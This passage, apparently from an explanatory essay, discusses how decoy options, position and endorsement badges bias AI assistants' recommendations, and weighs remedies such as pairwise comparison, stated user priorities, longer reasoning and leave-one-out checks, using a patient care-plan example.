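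If the model scores each option in a separate request, adding plan D cannot change the scores of A and B, so there is no need to identify decoys. But separate scoring can lower accuracy and give two acceptable options the same score, as noted in the discussion of value tests. Ties are a serious problem here because close choices are the ones that decoys can influence.

Comparing options in pairs better isolates the choice between A and B from the decoy, D, but the decoy effect can return when the software combines the results. Suppose the assistant picks A over B half the time, B over D every time and A over D 60% of the time. Without D, A and B tie. If the software adds up each option's win rates, B gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and A gets 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so B leads even though the comparison between A and B hasn't changed. The software should delete D before counting, or use only the direct comparison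 between the two leading options.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

Warnings have not worked well. In the hiring experiment, a detailed explanation of decoys did not reduce their average effect, and Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore position did little to stop them favouring certain places on the page. A model that has been told what to disregard still has to work out what it would have chosen otherwise.

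Telling an agent what the user wants has worked better. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of endorsements nearly disappeared. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, the "Overall Pick" badge had less influence, although some position bias remained. Clear priorities might also protect against decoys, since they leave fewer choices nearly tied, but neither experiment tested this.

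Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested longer reasoning, which might seem a more general remedy, but did not test it on the decoy effect. The study gave seven models 30 management scenarios and varied how many tokens they could use for reasoning. The scenarios covered anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make any model less biased. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, reasoning models scored 0.03 higher on average than similar models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The amount of reasoning also varied less than planned. When Kraishan raised the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5's use rose only from 437 to 620 tokens, and GPT-5.1 used almost the same number at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often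 exceeded the lowest limit.

The results are therefore a reason not to assume that more reasoning removes biases in general, but they don't show how it changes the decoy effect. Reasoning could weaken the effect, or it could only let the model produce an argument for the target. Most of the six biases were also in the opposite direction from those seen in people, so human results are a poor guide to what a decoy would do in these models.

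A one-line instruction looked slightly more promising against anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios where it was tested. But the average reduction was only 0.015, from an effect of about 0.16, and fell just short of statistical significance.

### When people disagree about which option is worse

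Deleting dominated options is risky in value dilemmas because some patients might, for example, like plan D's fixed visiting hour. Software that deletes D on the assumption that everyone dislikes fixed hours makes part of the value judgment for the patient. It should delete an option automatically only if people with different priorities would agree that another option is better. For example, it could usually delete a plan that has the same nurse, drug and visiting hours as another plan but a higher price.

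Asking about priorities still works when dominance is disputed, provided the assistant asks before it shows the patient any plans, so that the list cannot influence the answer. The assistant should also ask what limits the patient would put on a priority, because the agents in the shopping experiment largely neglected other priorities once the prompt mentioned one. An assistant told only "I want to stay in charge of my pills" could ignore a serious risk to the patient's health. It would help to know that the patient would accept a nurse after missing two doses in a week.

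Scoring each plan separately is still useful, mainly for ruling out plans the patient would find unacceptable. For the remaining plans, the assistant can make its recommendation several times with the full list and several times with each option left out. If it recommends B with D on the list but A without it, the recommendation depends on D, whether or not D is worse than B. The assistant could then tell the patient that the choice between A and B is close and explain what each would mean for independence and health.

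People can use this check without agreeing about dominance, but it does not show whether the change was a mistake. For example, a locked ward on the list might be evidence about the patient's health, so someone would have to ask the doctors why it is there. The check also cannot reveal plans missing from the list. To look for those, the assistant could draw up several lists in separate conversations, or ask the patient and the doctors for their own suggestions before it recommends anything.
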